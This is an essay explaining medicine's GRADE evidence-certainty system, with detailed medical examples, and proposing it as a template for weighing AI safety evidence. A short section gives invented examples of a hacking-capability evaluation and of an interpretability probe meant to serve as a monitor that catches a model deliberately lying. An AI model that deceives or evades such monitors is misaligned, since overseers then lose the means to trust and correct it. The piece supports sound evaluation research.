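# Rating the certainty of AI safety evidence: medicine's GRADE system as a template

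## What is GRADE, and why consider it for AI safety evidence?

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the most widely used system in medicine for rating how certain a body of evidence is. A panel writing a treatment guideline on a blood thinner, for example, gathers the studies on the drug and uses GRADE's shared list of reasons for trusting the results more or less. The panel then rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. A separate part of GRADE covers how strongly the panel should recommend the drug.

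According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the system grew out of an informal collaboration that began in 2000, and more than 120 organisations from over 20 countries now endorse or use it. They include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews (studies that collect and assess all the research on one question). Since 2006, the medical journal BMJ has asked clinical guideline writers to use GRADE if they can (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, *GRADE*, 2008).

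People who judge the safety of AI also have to decide how much weight to give evidence of uneven quality, and later findings have sometimes weakened evidence they relied on. GRADE's designers built it for medical treatments, so it may not transfer to AI safety. The comparison is still worth attempting because a GRADE reviewer who finds a flaw in the evidence lowers the rating, gives the reason, and keeps using the evidence.

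### From ranking study types to rating evidence

Early schemes graded medical evidence by the type of study that produced it. In 1979, for example, the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination classed randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, as good evidence (level I). It classed cohort and case-control studies, which observe people without assigning them a treatment, as fair (level II), and expert opinion as poor (level III). The strength of a recommendation followed directly from the level, so good evidence meant a strong recommendation.

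Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004), in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, say this scheme was easy to understand and apply, but too simple, and that it left the hard judgements implicit. Study type alone cannot settle whether a small, badly designed trial should count as level I, whether several trials that contradict one another should, or whether an observational study should stay at level II however convincing its results are.

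Other organisations produced their own schemes, and the number grew quickly. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* describes a 2002 US government review of 40 systems for grading the strength of a body of evidence, all from 2000 or earlier. A reader who came across a "level II" or a "grade B" had to know which scheme it came from to understand it.

The GRADE Working Group started from this confusion. It picked six prominent systems, and twelve assessors scored each one against twelve criteria, such as whether it was clear, whether it left out anything important, and whether its results were reproducible. Atkins and colleagues report that the assessors agreed poorly about the merits of the six, but agreed in discussion that none covered everything it should. Only the system from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine suited all four types of question they considered, which were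 whether a treatment works, whether it does harm, how to diagnose a condition, and how the condition is likely to develop. The group also compared the six with the systems of 51 organisations that had published guidelines, and found minor variations on the same approaches.

The test was not neutral, because the assessors went on to build GRADE and most had helped to develop one of the six systems. They had also neither trained on the criteria nor discussed them beforehand. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what GRADE's founders wanted than of how bad the older systems were. The founders accepted that any system needs judgement, but they wanted reviewers to make their judgements systematically and openly.

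In GRADE, study design sets the starting rating for a body of evidence, and evidence from randomised trials starts high. Reviewers can then lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision or publication bias, and in some circumstances they can raise it.

### What reviewers rate

Reviewers give one GRADE rating to each body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on one outcome of one question. For example, in a review of blood thinners for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, the results on stroke and on bleeding are separate bodies of evidence. They can get different ratings even when they come from the same trials. Cochrane's summary tables therefore have a separate row for each important outcome, up to seven.

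The older systems often blurred this distinction. According to Atkins and colleagues, some of the disagreement among their assessors probably arose because some were thinking of the quality of a single study and others of the quality of the evidence across studies. The group also decided that a systematic review should not count as a grade of evidence in its own right, because a careful review might find excellent trials that agree, poor studies that conflict, or nothing at all.

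Before rating any evidence, reviewers need a target question, the one the decision-maker needs answered. Medicine states it in four parts under the acronym PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For the blood thinner, the population might be adults with atrial fibrillation, the intervention the new drug, the comparison an older drug, and the outcome a stroke within five years. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025) opens a series that restates the essentials of the system, and it covers how to formulate this question before it turns to certainty. This order makes sense because the available studies may have enrolled younger patients or stopped after one year, and reviewers can recognize that as a shortcoming only if they have already written down the question.

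### What "certainty" means

GRADE has called what it rates "quality of evidence", then "confidence in the estimates", and most recently "certainty of evidence". The three terms refer to the same concept, but its definition has changed. It used to be how confident reviewers were that an estimate was correct, or adequate to support a decision. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) defined it more exactly as how sure reviewers can be that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range.

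They illustrate the difference with an imaginary treatment for preventing strokes. In pooled trials, it prevents strokes in 1.3% of patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.6% to 2.0%.

- If the treatment is cheap and has no serious side effects, a panel might recommend it for a reduction as small as 0.5%. The whole interval lies above that threshold. With no other serious concerns about the studies, certainty is high.
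- If the treatment also causes heart attacks in an extra 0.5% of patients, the panel might want a reduction of at least 1% in strokes. The best estimate still clears the bar, but part of the interval now falls below it, and certainty drops to moderate.

The stroke data are identical in the two cases. Only the claim that they have to support has changed.

Hultcrantz and colleagues make the same point with a real drug, ticagrelor, which may prevent about one death a year for every hundred typical patients who take it after a heart attack. Policy makers in a rich country might think a benefit of that size, or a smaller one, is worth paying for, and could then have high certainty that the drug meets their threshold. In a poor country, the money would have to come out of other care, so the threshold might be a 10% reduction in deaths. Policy makers there could have low certainty that the benefit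 is large enough, and perhaps even high certainty that it is not.

A rating therefore means little until reviewers state the threshold or range behind it. Low certainty that a treatment works well enough leaves the question open. It differs from high certainty that the treatment does not work well enough, which can justify advising against it.

The 2017 definition still stands. The 2017 paper also sorted thresholds by how much of the decision's context went into choosing them, using categories that some users found confusing. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) dropped the categories and kept the thresholds. The definition now covers associations and measures of accuracy as well as effects, so it can apply to how well a diagnostic test detects a disease.

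The four levels then read roughly as follows.

| Certainty rating | How sure reviewers are that the true effect lies where they have placed it |
|---|---|
| High | Very sure |
| Moderate | Fairly sure, though the effect may possibly lie on the other side of the threshold or outside the range |
| Low | Not very sure; there is a real chance that the effect lies elsewhere |
| Very low | Hardly sure at all; the effect probably lies elsewhere |

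These are verbal categories whose definitions include no percentages. GRADE set out to reduce confusion, but Guyatt (2025) concedes in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that two decades of GRADE papers had left users with instructions that were partly out of date and poorly organised.

### Certainty is separate from the strength of a recommendation

GRADE separates recommendations from evidence levels, which the Canadian scheme of 1979 tied together. A panel first rates the certainty of the evidence, then decides whether to recommend for or against the treatment and whether that recommendation is strong or conditional (also called weak). BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* describes a strong recommendation as one that all or almost all people would follow, and a weak one as one on which informed people are likely to make different choices.

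Excellent evidence can therefore lead to a weak recommendation. If large, well-run trials established that a drug prevents some strokes and causes about as much serious bleeding, the panel would be very sure of the facts, but patients could still reasonably disagree about taking it. *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*, a review of guideline methods in paediatric surgery, notes that under GRADE lower-quality evidence can also support a strong recommendation, provided that the panel explains its reasoning openly. Still, uncertain evidence is often a reason for caution. Guyatt and colleagues warned in 2008 that panels that ignore the quality of evidence can give misguided advice, and cited hormone replacement therapy after the menopause as an example.

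This separation may be the most useful part of the design for people outside medicine, because it lets them agree on how good the evidence is while still disagreeing about what to do.

### Three kinds of AI safety evidence

The GRADE Working Group's vision statement refers to better decisions "across all sectors", but its stated mission concerns health. The group says that anyone who claims to have used GRADE should explicitly consider every GRADE criterion, rate each important outcome, and preferably work from systematic reviews. It discourages "modified GRADE approaches". Someone who applies the criteria to an AI system is borrowing ideas from GRADE, and the resulting ratings do not carry the group's authority.

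Three kinds of evidence often bear on whether an AI model is safe enough to use. One is an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. In an invented example, testers give a language model 50 hacking tasks that a junior security specialist could manage. The model solves 3, and its developer concludes that it would be little help to a criminal.

Interpretability findings come from studying a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers might train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and find that it distinguishes the model's honest statements from its deliberate falsehoods 95% of the time. That would give them some reason to think that a monitor based on the probe could catch the model lying in ordinary use.

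Other results concern safety training, the additional training developers use to try to make a model behave more safely. An imaginary model might comply with 60 out of 100 requests for dangerous instructions before this training and with 2 after it. The developer infers that the model will also refuse when members of the public ask.

All three conclusions go further than the measurements behind them. The developer in the hacking example wants to know what criminals could do with the model if they had weeks to spend and could help it when it got stuck, but has only a score on 50 tasks. In GRADE's terms, the available evidence does not quite match the target question. The choice of threshold also matters, because a score of 3 out of 50 might be good evidence that the model cannot replace a professional hacker but much weaker evidence that it could never speed one up.

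### When a later finding weakens the evidence

Suppose a second team reads the logs of the hacking test and finds that software the model needed had crashed in 20 of the 50 tasks. The model may still be of little use to a criminal, but its low score is now a weaker reason to believe that. This is an undercutting finding, meaning that it weakens the link between the evidence and the conclusion without showing the conclusion to be false. If the team had instead seen the model break into a company's network, they would have had evidence against the conclusion itself.

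A scheme that ranks evidence by type cannot take such a discovery into account. The hacking test keeps its rank after someone reads the logs because it is still an evaluation, just as a badly run trial remained level I evidence on the Canadian task force's scale.

Without a way to record partial damage to evidence, people tend either to ignore the damage or to reject evidence it didn't affect. The developer can keep citing 3 out of 50, perhaps with a footnote about the crashes. A critic can decide that evaluations are worthless and throw out the 30 tasks that ran properly, along with every other test of the same kind, including those whose software worked.

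A graded rating offers an option between the two. If reviewers had rated the evidence from the hacking test as moderate, they could lower the rating to low, record the software failure as the reason, and keep using the remaining evidence. If someone later fixed the software and reran the 20 tasks, the recorded reason would show which part of the rating to reconsider.

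## How does GRADE lower certainty without discarding evidence?

Anyone who wants to lower the rating of the hacking test has to decide what counts as a reason and how far each reason should lower it. GRADE has a set procedure for this, in which reviewers rate down by one level, or occasionally two, for each serious weakness they find. The studies normally stay in the analysis whatever the final rating.

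Core GRADE, a seven-part BMJ series that Guyatt and colleagues began in 2025, is the current short version of the procedure. It covers choices between two ways of treating a patient.

### Choosing the threshold

Reviewers first decide what they want to be certain about. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds. Reviewers can use the null, meaning no effect, to assess whether a treatment does anything. To assess whether it does enough to matter, they can use the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would regard as important.

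The minimal important difference has to be an absolute amount. A drug that halves the risk of death might lower it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%, and patients would see those as very different benefits. Someone has to judge the smallest benefit worth having, and Guyatt and colleagues say that this judgement should reflect the values of the patients concerned. Review authors who would rather leave it to a guideline panel can use the null (no effect) as the threshold instead, but they may still have to make a similar judgement. If the best estimate is close to zero, they would naturally conclude that the treatment makes little or no difference, and they then have to say how much counts as "little".

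Reviewers also use the best estimate to decide which claim to rate. If it is larger than the minimal important difference, they rate their certainty that the treatment has an important effect. If it is smaller, they rate their certainty that the effect is unimportant. *Assessing the certainty of the evidence in systematic reviews* (Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt, 2024) adds that reviewers must fix their thresholds in advance. Someone who has already seen the results could pick the threshold that produces the rating they want.

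### Setting the starting level

In Core GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low certainty. When chance does not decide who gets a treatment, the people who take it may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but others may remain. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this problem, called residual confounding, as the reason for the low start.

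The starting level also depends on the question. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt illustrate this with six observational studies in which people who ate more breakfast cereal had about a 15% lower risk of dying. If the question is whether eating cereal prevents deaths, randomised trials would be the best design, so these studies start at low. If the question is only whether cereal eaters die less often, perhaps because of other things they do, observational studies are the right design and the evidence starts at high. The six studies had inconsistent results, so the rating drops one level in both cases. The same data therefore provide very low certainty that cereal prevents deaths and moderate certainty that cereal eaters die less often.

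A study without a comparison group normally provides very low certainty evidence, but GRADE makes an exception for harms that only the treatment could plausibly have caused. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had outpatient colonoscopies. Within 30 days, hospitals admitted 1.64 per 1,000 of them with intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. The study had no comparison group, but hardly anyone suffers these injuries in a given month without a colonoscopy. Almost nothing else could explain them, so the study provides high certainty evidence of harm.

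### Risk of bias

Reviewers first look for bias in each study. In a randomised trial, they check whether staff could have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get, whether patients, clinicians and assessors knew who was getting which treatment, and how many patients' results are missing. They then rate the study's risk of bias as low or high. The rating can differ between outcomes of the same trial, because an assessor who knows which patients took the drug might score their pain as milder but is unlikely to record deaths incorrectly.

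Because the rating covers the whole body of evidence, reviewers check how much the weaker studies contribute to it. Statisticians give more weight to more precise studies when they pool results. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that studies at high risk of bias dominate if they carry more than about 55% to 65% of the total weight, in which case reviewers usually lower the rating. One review examined whether adding the antibiotic azithromycin to standard treatment for gum disease reduced bleeding. Only one of its four trials was at low risk of bias, and that trial had 28 patients and 15% of the weight. The reviewers pooled all four trials and lowered the rating.

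A study at high risk of bias may still have reached the right answer, so reviewers can check its results against those of stronger studies if the stronger ones carry enough weight. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three trials at low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by about one day, while six at high risk put the reduction at more than four days. The reviewers relied on the three better trials and did not rate down the certainty of the evidence. This is one of the few points at which GRADE reviewers set evidence aside, and they do so only after comparing the results. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the trials at low and high risk of bias gave similar results, so the reviewers kept all six and again did not rate down.

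The direction of the likely bias matters too. In a set of malaria trials, clinicians knew which patients were taking an extra drug, primaquine, which would have made them quicker to blame it for any symptoms. Yet the trials showed no increase in side effects with primaquine. The reviewers did not lower the rating, because a bias that would have exaggerated the drug's harm was no reason to doubt that the harm was small.

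Much of this depends on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that classed a study as having a high risk of bias if it had one serious flaw, another that required two, and a third that required three. They consider a cut-off of one or two reasonable and ask reviewers to state and justify their choice. They also admit that nobody knows how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

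### Inconsistency

Studies of the same treatment often produce different results, and reviewers must decide whether the differences are large enough to worry about. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking at a forest plot, which shows each study's estimate and confidence interval on its own line. Reviewers check how far apart the estimates are, how much the intervals overlap, and whether the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold.

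Thirteen trials tested injecting local anaesthetic around the knee after knee replacement. On average, the injections reduced pain by 14 points on a 100-point scale, but the results ranged from no reduction to 36 points. Twelve of the 13 trials favoured the injections, so the results are consistent enough to leave the certainty rating unchanged if the question is whether injections relieve pain at all. But reviewers would lower the rating if the question is whether injections reduce pain by at least 10 points, because eight trials reached that threshold and five did not.

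Many reviewers also use a statistic called I², the percentage of the variation between studies that chance does not explain. In the knee trials it was 95%, but I² can be very high simply because each study is precise, and its calculation does not involve the threshold. Guyatt and colleagues say that serious inconsistency is rare when I² is below 30% and becomes more likely as it rises, but they decline to give a firm cut-off.

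*GRADE guidance 36* clarifies that inconsistency refers only to variation in results, not to differences in how researchers ran their studies. If trials in different countries and age groups have consistent results, that variety makes it easier to apply the findings widely.

### Splitting the evidence by subgroup

Conflicting results sometimes have a good explanation. For instance, if a drug helps older patients but not younger ones, trials with different mixes of ages can disagree. GRADE reviewers lower the certainty rating for conflicting results only when they cannot explain the differences, which gives them an incentive to find explanations. If they search enough, they will usually find a pattern that is due to chance.

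To guard against this, Guyatt and colleagues ask reviewers to write down their hypotheses before they look at the results. Ideally, there should be no more than three, each supported by earlier research or biology, and each should state a direction (for example, that the drug will work *better* in older patients). Researchers reviewing when to start HIV drugs in people who also had tuberculosis expected an early start to be worse for patients with very few CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. If anything, the results leaned the other way, and chance could easily explain the difference. A reviewer who had made no prediction might have been tempted to report it as a finding.

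Even when researchers correctly predicted a difference between groups of patients, reviewers consider how likely it is that chance produced it, how many hypotheses the researchers tested, and whether the comparison comes from within individual studies. Comparing older and younger patients in the same trial is more convincing than comparing a trial in older people with a separate trial in younger people, because the two trials probably differ in other ways.

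Guyatt and colleagues apply these criteria to trials of beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, in patients with heart failure. The risk of death was 18% lower for every five beats per minute by which the drugs slowed the heart. The researchers had predicted this relationship, and chance was an unlikely explanation (P=0.006). But they had tested 12 hypotheses, and they compared results only between trials, not within them. Guyatt and colleagues rate the relationship's overall credibility as moderate.

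If a subgroup effect is at least moderately credible, reviewers write a separate question for each group and rate the evidence for each on all five reasons. Suppose large trials in older patients consistently show a benefit, while a few small trials in younger patients are inconclusive. If pooled, the evidence would lose a level for inconsistency. After the split, the evidence for older patients could keep its high rating, and the evidence for younger patients might drop to low because there is so little of it. If the subgroup effect is not credible, reviewers keep the evidence together and lower the rating for everyone because of the unexplained disagreement.

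Guyatt and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims a subgroup effect, since relative effects are usually similar across groups of patients.

### Indirectness

Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the target question. Reviewers check the population, intervention, comparison and outcome for mismatches and judge whether each is likely to change the effect substantially. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a difference alone isn't enough to lower the rating. If there is no reason to think a drug works differently in women, reviewers can apply results to them from trials that mostly enrolled men without lowering the rating.

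The comparison made in a trial can differ seriously from the one a doctor needs. In eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs, for example, manufacturers compared their products with haloperidol, an older drug, at 20 mg a day. That is well above the recommended dose, which would make the newer drugs' side effects seem milder. The trials are therefore only indirect evidence of how the newer drugs compare with haloperidol at a normal dose.

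Whether evidence is indirect can also depend on who is asking. Researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly assigned more than 84,000 people to be invited to a screening colonoscopy or not. The invitation reduced the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. Many of those invited never came, including two thirds of those in Poland. For a health ministry considering a screening programme, the 18% figure is direct evidence, because some people will ignore the ministry's invitations too. It is less direct for a patient who has already decided to attend and wants to know what the colonoscopy itself would do. A separate analysis of the Norwegian data estimated that attending reduced the risk by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000. That figure is more direct for the patient but more open to bias, since people who attend screening may differ from those who don't.

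Indirectness is easy to confuse with inconsistency because both involve effects that might vary between groups, but they differ in what data exist. If trials enrolled both older and younger people, reviewers can test whether the effect varies with age. If the target population is older people but nearly all the evidence comes from younger ones, reviewers have to reason from biology or similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure.

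As with bias, reviewers should consider which way the mismatch shifts the result. In some kidney cancer trials, patients who got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib, which made it harder to measure each drug's separate effect. But patients who started on sunitinib and related drugs still lived longer, and the switching could only have narrowed the gap. There was no need to rate down the evidence, because the conclusion that sunitinib is better was safe.

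Reviewers usually lower the certainty rating by one level for a mismatch that is likely to change the effect substantially. They most often lower it by two levels when a study used a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as a blood test instead of broken bones.

### Imprecision

Reviewers usually rate down for imprecision if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, so certainty in the imaginary stroke treatment fell from high to moderate when the panel set the threshold at a 1% reduction.

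GRADE can lower certainty by two levels when the confidence interval is very wide. In a review of lower doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. But the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so the data were consistent with both an important benefit and an important harm.

When reviewers can't decide whether to lower certainty by one level or two, Guyatt and colleagues suggest that they imagine explaining the result in plain language. In GRADE's standard wording, a treatment "likely" has an effect when certainty is moderate and "may" have one when certainty is low. For the vasculitis review, "may reduce deaths" is clearly the more honest description, which suggests lowering certainty by two levels.

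An interval that stays clear of the threshold can still be misleading, because early trials sometimes show very large benefits that later ones fail to reproduce. If a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than about 30% or 40%, reviewers therefore calculate how many patients a single trial would need to detect a smaller reduction of 20% or 25%. GRADE calls this number the optimal information size. If all the studies together have fewer patients, reviewers lower the certainty rating. They can consider lowering it by two levels if the upper end of the interval for a relative risk is at least three times the lower end.

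### Publication bias

Studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Researchers may not submit them, journals may reject them, and companies may withhold them. *Core GRADE 4* gives the example of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read only the journals would therefore have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive.

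In that case, researchers could compare the published trials with the FDA's records, but reviewers usually have to guess at what is missing. Guyatt and colleagues advise them to be suspicious when all the available studies are small and industry paid for most or all of them. For instance, a review of flavonoids (plant compounds) for haemorrhoids found large benefits in 11 trials, but all had industry sponsors and none had more than 234 participants.

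Reviewers can also draw a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the overall average. If many small studies have good results and very few have bad ones, some studies with bad results may not have been published. But small studies can also produce better results because they are more biased, or because their staff delivered the treatment more carefully, and the plot is of little use with fewer than ten studies. Because the evidence is often ambiguous, reviewers describe publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and lower the certainty rating only in the second case.

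### Counting one flaw twice

Separate flaws can each lower a rating. In a review of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve, reviewers lowered randomised trial evidence from high to very low certainty because of imprecision, inconsistency and indirectness. The system should work this way, as long as reviewers don't count a single flaw under two headings.

Checklists for assessing risk of bias can lead reviewers to count one problem twice. Guyatt and colleagues found that some include items that GRADE treats as imprecision or indirectness. If a trial scores poorly on a checklist because it was small, a reviewer might rate the evidence down for risk of bias, then again for imprecision because the confidence interval is wide. The shortage of patients would then lower the certainty from high to low, when it should have lowered it only to moderate.

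Reviewers can also count confounding twice. In Core GRADE, non-randomised studies start at low certainty because of confounding. ROBINS-I, a popular tool for assessing these studies, instead includes it in the risk of bias. According to Guyatt and colleagues, both approaches should lead to the same final rating. The double counting occurs when a reviewer starts the evidence at low and then rates it down again for residual confounding identified with ROBINS-I.

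Core GRADE specifies which heading some flaws belong under. If researchers measured an outcome but left it out because the result was unfavourable, reviewers treat this as publication bias. If researchers reported the outcome but chose the most favourable of several analyses, reviewers treat this as risk of bias.

### Rating up

Non-randomised evidence doesn't have to stay at low. If reviewers have found no further reason to rate it down, they can consider raising it.

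The most common justification for raising a rating is a large effect. Hidden differences between patients can easily produce a small effect, but modelling studies suggest that they are unlikely to double a risk and very unlikely to multiply it by five. Guyatt and colleagues therefore suggest that reviewers consider adding one level if a treatment or exposure at least roughly doubles or halves a risk, and two if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. In observational studies, the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (95% interval 2.98 to 6.68), which would justify one extra level. The case is stronger when the effect is rapid or when patients would otherwise steadily get worse. For example, doctors did not need a formal study to establish that adrenaline works for anaphylactic shock.

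Reviewers can also rate certainty up if larger doses have larger effects. For example, each additional unit of radiotherapy after prostate surgery was associated with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But this kind of pattern can mislead. Several studies found that the more coffee people drank, the more likely they were to get pancreatic cancer. Smoking caused the cancer, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

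A third justification applies when any remaining bias would have worked against the result. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still do better than healthier ones who did not get it. The difference in health would have made the drug look worse than it is, so the true benefit is probably at least as large as the observed one.

GRADE sources differ on whether to include this third reason. Brignardello-Petersen and Guyatt list it, as do the Italian paediatric societies in their *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*. *Core GRADE 4* lists only large effects and dose-response, but reviewers using Core GRADE can still use the same reasoning to avoid rating down, as in the primaquine trials.

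### A worked example: bleeding with mechanical heart valves

Some patients on dialysis for kidney failure also need a new heart valve. Surgeons can implant a mechanical valve or a bioprosthetic one, which contains animal tissue. Unlike patients with a bioprosthetic valve, those with a mechanical valve have to take a blood thinner such as warfarin long term. Patients and surgeons need to know, among other things, how much extra bleeding a mechanical valve would cause.

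*Mechanical versus bioprosthetic valves in chronic dialysis* (2022) searched for studies of dialysis patients who had received either kind of valve. Guyatt and colleagues use this review to show how indirect evidence can help. The only studies that compared the two valves directly were observational, and they provided very low certainty evidence for one key bleeding outcome.

The reviewers then widened their search and found five randomised trials that compared warfarin with a placebo in other groups of patients. In the pooled results, people who took warfarin bled about three times as often as people who took a placebo (rate ratio 2.99, 95% interval 1.46 to 6.13).

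Because the evidence came from randomised trials, its certainty rating started at high. The whole interval for the rate ratio lies above 1, the value that would mean no difference, so there was no need to rate down for imprecision if the question was whether bleeding increases at all. But the participants were not dialysis patients with new heart valves, so the reviewers took off one level for indirectness and ended with moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

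If 2 in every 100 patients would bleed in a year without warfarin (an invented figure), a rate ratio of 2.99 would raise that to about 6 in 100, with an interval of about 3 to 12. A panel that considered only a large increase important might therefore have rated the same trials lower.

A drug's benefits may depend heavily on the illness, but its side effects are often similar whatever the patient is taking it for. Guyatt and colleagues say that evidence of harm in patients with other illnesses may therefore lose only one level for indirectness, or none.

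The treatment of imprecision is more debatable. The upper end of the interval is about four times the lower end, a ratio above the threshold at which *Core GRADE 2* suggests considering rating down two levels for a large effect. But that check is meant to catch results that seem too good to be true, and blood thinners are expected to cause bleeding. A cautious reviewer could still reasonably have rated the certainty as low. Even then, the indirect evidence would have been more informative than the direct comparison of valves.

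### Why very low certainty evidence is better than none

The valve reviewers could have stopped when the direct evidence turned out to be poor. According to Guyatt and colleagues, guideline panels sometimes do something similar by declaring that there is no evidence on a treatment for children when they mean that nobody has tested it in children. Paediatricians in that position routinely draw on what they know about adults. One panel writing a guideline on pancreatitis in children found very little research on antibiotics for that age group, so it based its recommendation on studies of adults.

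Guyatt and colleagues argue that even very low certainty evidence is a better basis for a decision than no evidence. Doctors have to treat patients either way, and panel members who exclude weak evidence are likely to rely on it informally. In a study of recommendations that guideline panels had labelled "expert opinion", most rested on indirect evidence. A formal rating shows readers what the evidence is and how well it fits the question, which they could not tell from those guidelines.

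Keeping weak evidence is risky. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, indirect evidence encouraged misplaced enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin, two drugs that doctors already used for other diseases. The rating protects against this only if people cite it along with the evidence.

Readers also need the reasons behind a rating. According to *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, a rating cannot fall below very low however many flaws reviewers find. The bottom category therefore includes observational studies with one serious weakness alongside evidence with four or five. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the reasons are recorded. A new trial might be enough to fix the first, while the second might need an entirely different programme of research.

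## What does medicine do when a new finding undermines evidence it trusted?

Reviewers rate the evidence available at the time, and later findings can weaken even a well-run trial. Medical panels usually keep the trial but lower the certainty rating. If they doubt that the trial's data are real, they remove it.

### Covid-19 antibodies after omicron

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, doctors gave some patients monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to the virus's spike protein and neutralise the virus. As Horby, Emberson and colleagues recount in *Sotrovimab versus usual care in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (2025), a UK trial called RECOVERY tested a pair of antibodies, casirivimab and imdevimab, in nearly 10,000 hospital patients in 2020 and 2021. Among patients who had not yet made their own antibodies, the drugs reduced deaths within 28 days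 from 30% to 24%. In a separate trial of people with early infections, an antibody called sotrovimab reduced the risk of hospital admission or death by 79%. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended both treatments.

The omicron variant, which became dominant worldwide in December 2021, had a different spike protein, and in laboratory tests it was highly resistant to casirivimab and imdevimab. Sotrovimab lost only a little potency against BA.1, the first form of omicron, but much more against the next form, BA.2. *Evaluating in vivo effectiveness of sotrovimab for the treatment of Omicron* cites a laboratory study in which it took about 50 times as much sotrovimab to halve the number of infected spots with BA.2 as with the original virus.

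The WHO panel had no trials of the antibodies in patients with the new variants. According to Guyatt and colleagues, it reasoned that the population in its target question had changed from people infected with the earlier viruses to those infected with the later ones. This made the old trials only very indirect evidence, and the panel thought the drugs very unlikely to work. In September 2022 it strongly recommended against both treatments. BMJ's *WHO strongly advises against antibody treatments for covid-19 patients* reports the panel's view that almost all well-informed patients would decline them.

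Nobody had found a mistake in the trials, and their results still held for the patients who had taken part. Under GRADE, the panel could keep the trials on record while treating them as a poor guide to the drugs' future effects.

The laboratory finding was also indirect evidence, because neutralising a virus in a dish is different from saving a patient. Horby and colleagues point out that after a normal dose, the concentration of sotrovimab in the blood was still around 100 times the level that has half the maximum effect on BA.2 in the laboratory. A drug that has lost most of its potency can still work if the dose is large enough.

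RECOVERY then tested this. From January 2022 to March 2024, its researchers randomly assigned 1,723 patients with covid-19 pneumonia to usual care alone or usual care plus sotrovimab at double the licensed dose. Nearly all the patients whose virus they sequenced had omicron. Overall, 21% of patients assigned sotrovimab died within 28 days, compared with 22% of those who were not, a difference that chance could easily explain. But among patients with high levels of a viral protein in their blood, 23% died with sotrovimab and 29% without it. The researchers had chosen these patients as their main group before they saw the results by treatment.

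This result is encouraging but fragile. The confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from 1% to 44%, and the researchers admit that they could have set the cutoff between "high" and "low" differently. *Sotrovimab in Hospitalized Patients with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant Infection*, a German study that compared 185 treated patients with similar untreated ones, found no difference in deaths, although the patients were not randomly assigned to treatment.

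The WHO panel could not have known any of this in 2022, and variants with high-level resistance to sotrovimab had become dominant by early 2024 anyway. Still, the panel made strong recommendations against both sotrovimab and casirivimab-imdevimab, even though the case against sotrovimab was weaker.

### Glucose monitors and other moving targets

Medical devices can change faster than researchers can test them, so by the time a trial of one model has finished, patients may be using another. Continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, reached the US market in the late 1990s. The early sensors lasted a few days, while newer ones last for weeks or months, and some send their readings to a phone or control an insulin pump directly.

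Guyatt and colleagues describe how guideline panels on diabetes technology have gone back and forth between excluding studies of obsolete systems and including them but rating the evidence as less certain because it is indirect.

Each choice has a drawback. If a panel excludes the old studies, the remaining evidence matches the target question but may come from very few patients, so the panel could lower the rating for imprecision instead. If the panel includes the old studies, it has more data, but about devices that nobody will buy. Following GRADE's general advice on indirect evidence, reviewers could start with studies of current devices and use the older ones only if the direct evidence is of low or very low certainty.

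It also helps to ask how the change in technology would affect the results. If an inaccurate early sensor helped patients control their blood sugar, a more accurate one would probably help at least as much, so a panel could reasonably lower the rating only a little or not at all. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms, because an early monitor that only displayed a number could not have given anyone too much insulin, but a monitor that controls a pump might. Old studies could therefore be decent evidence that a new device helps patients while providing almost no evidence about its dangers.

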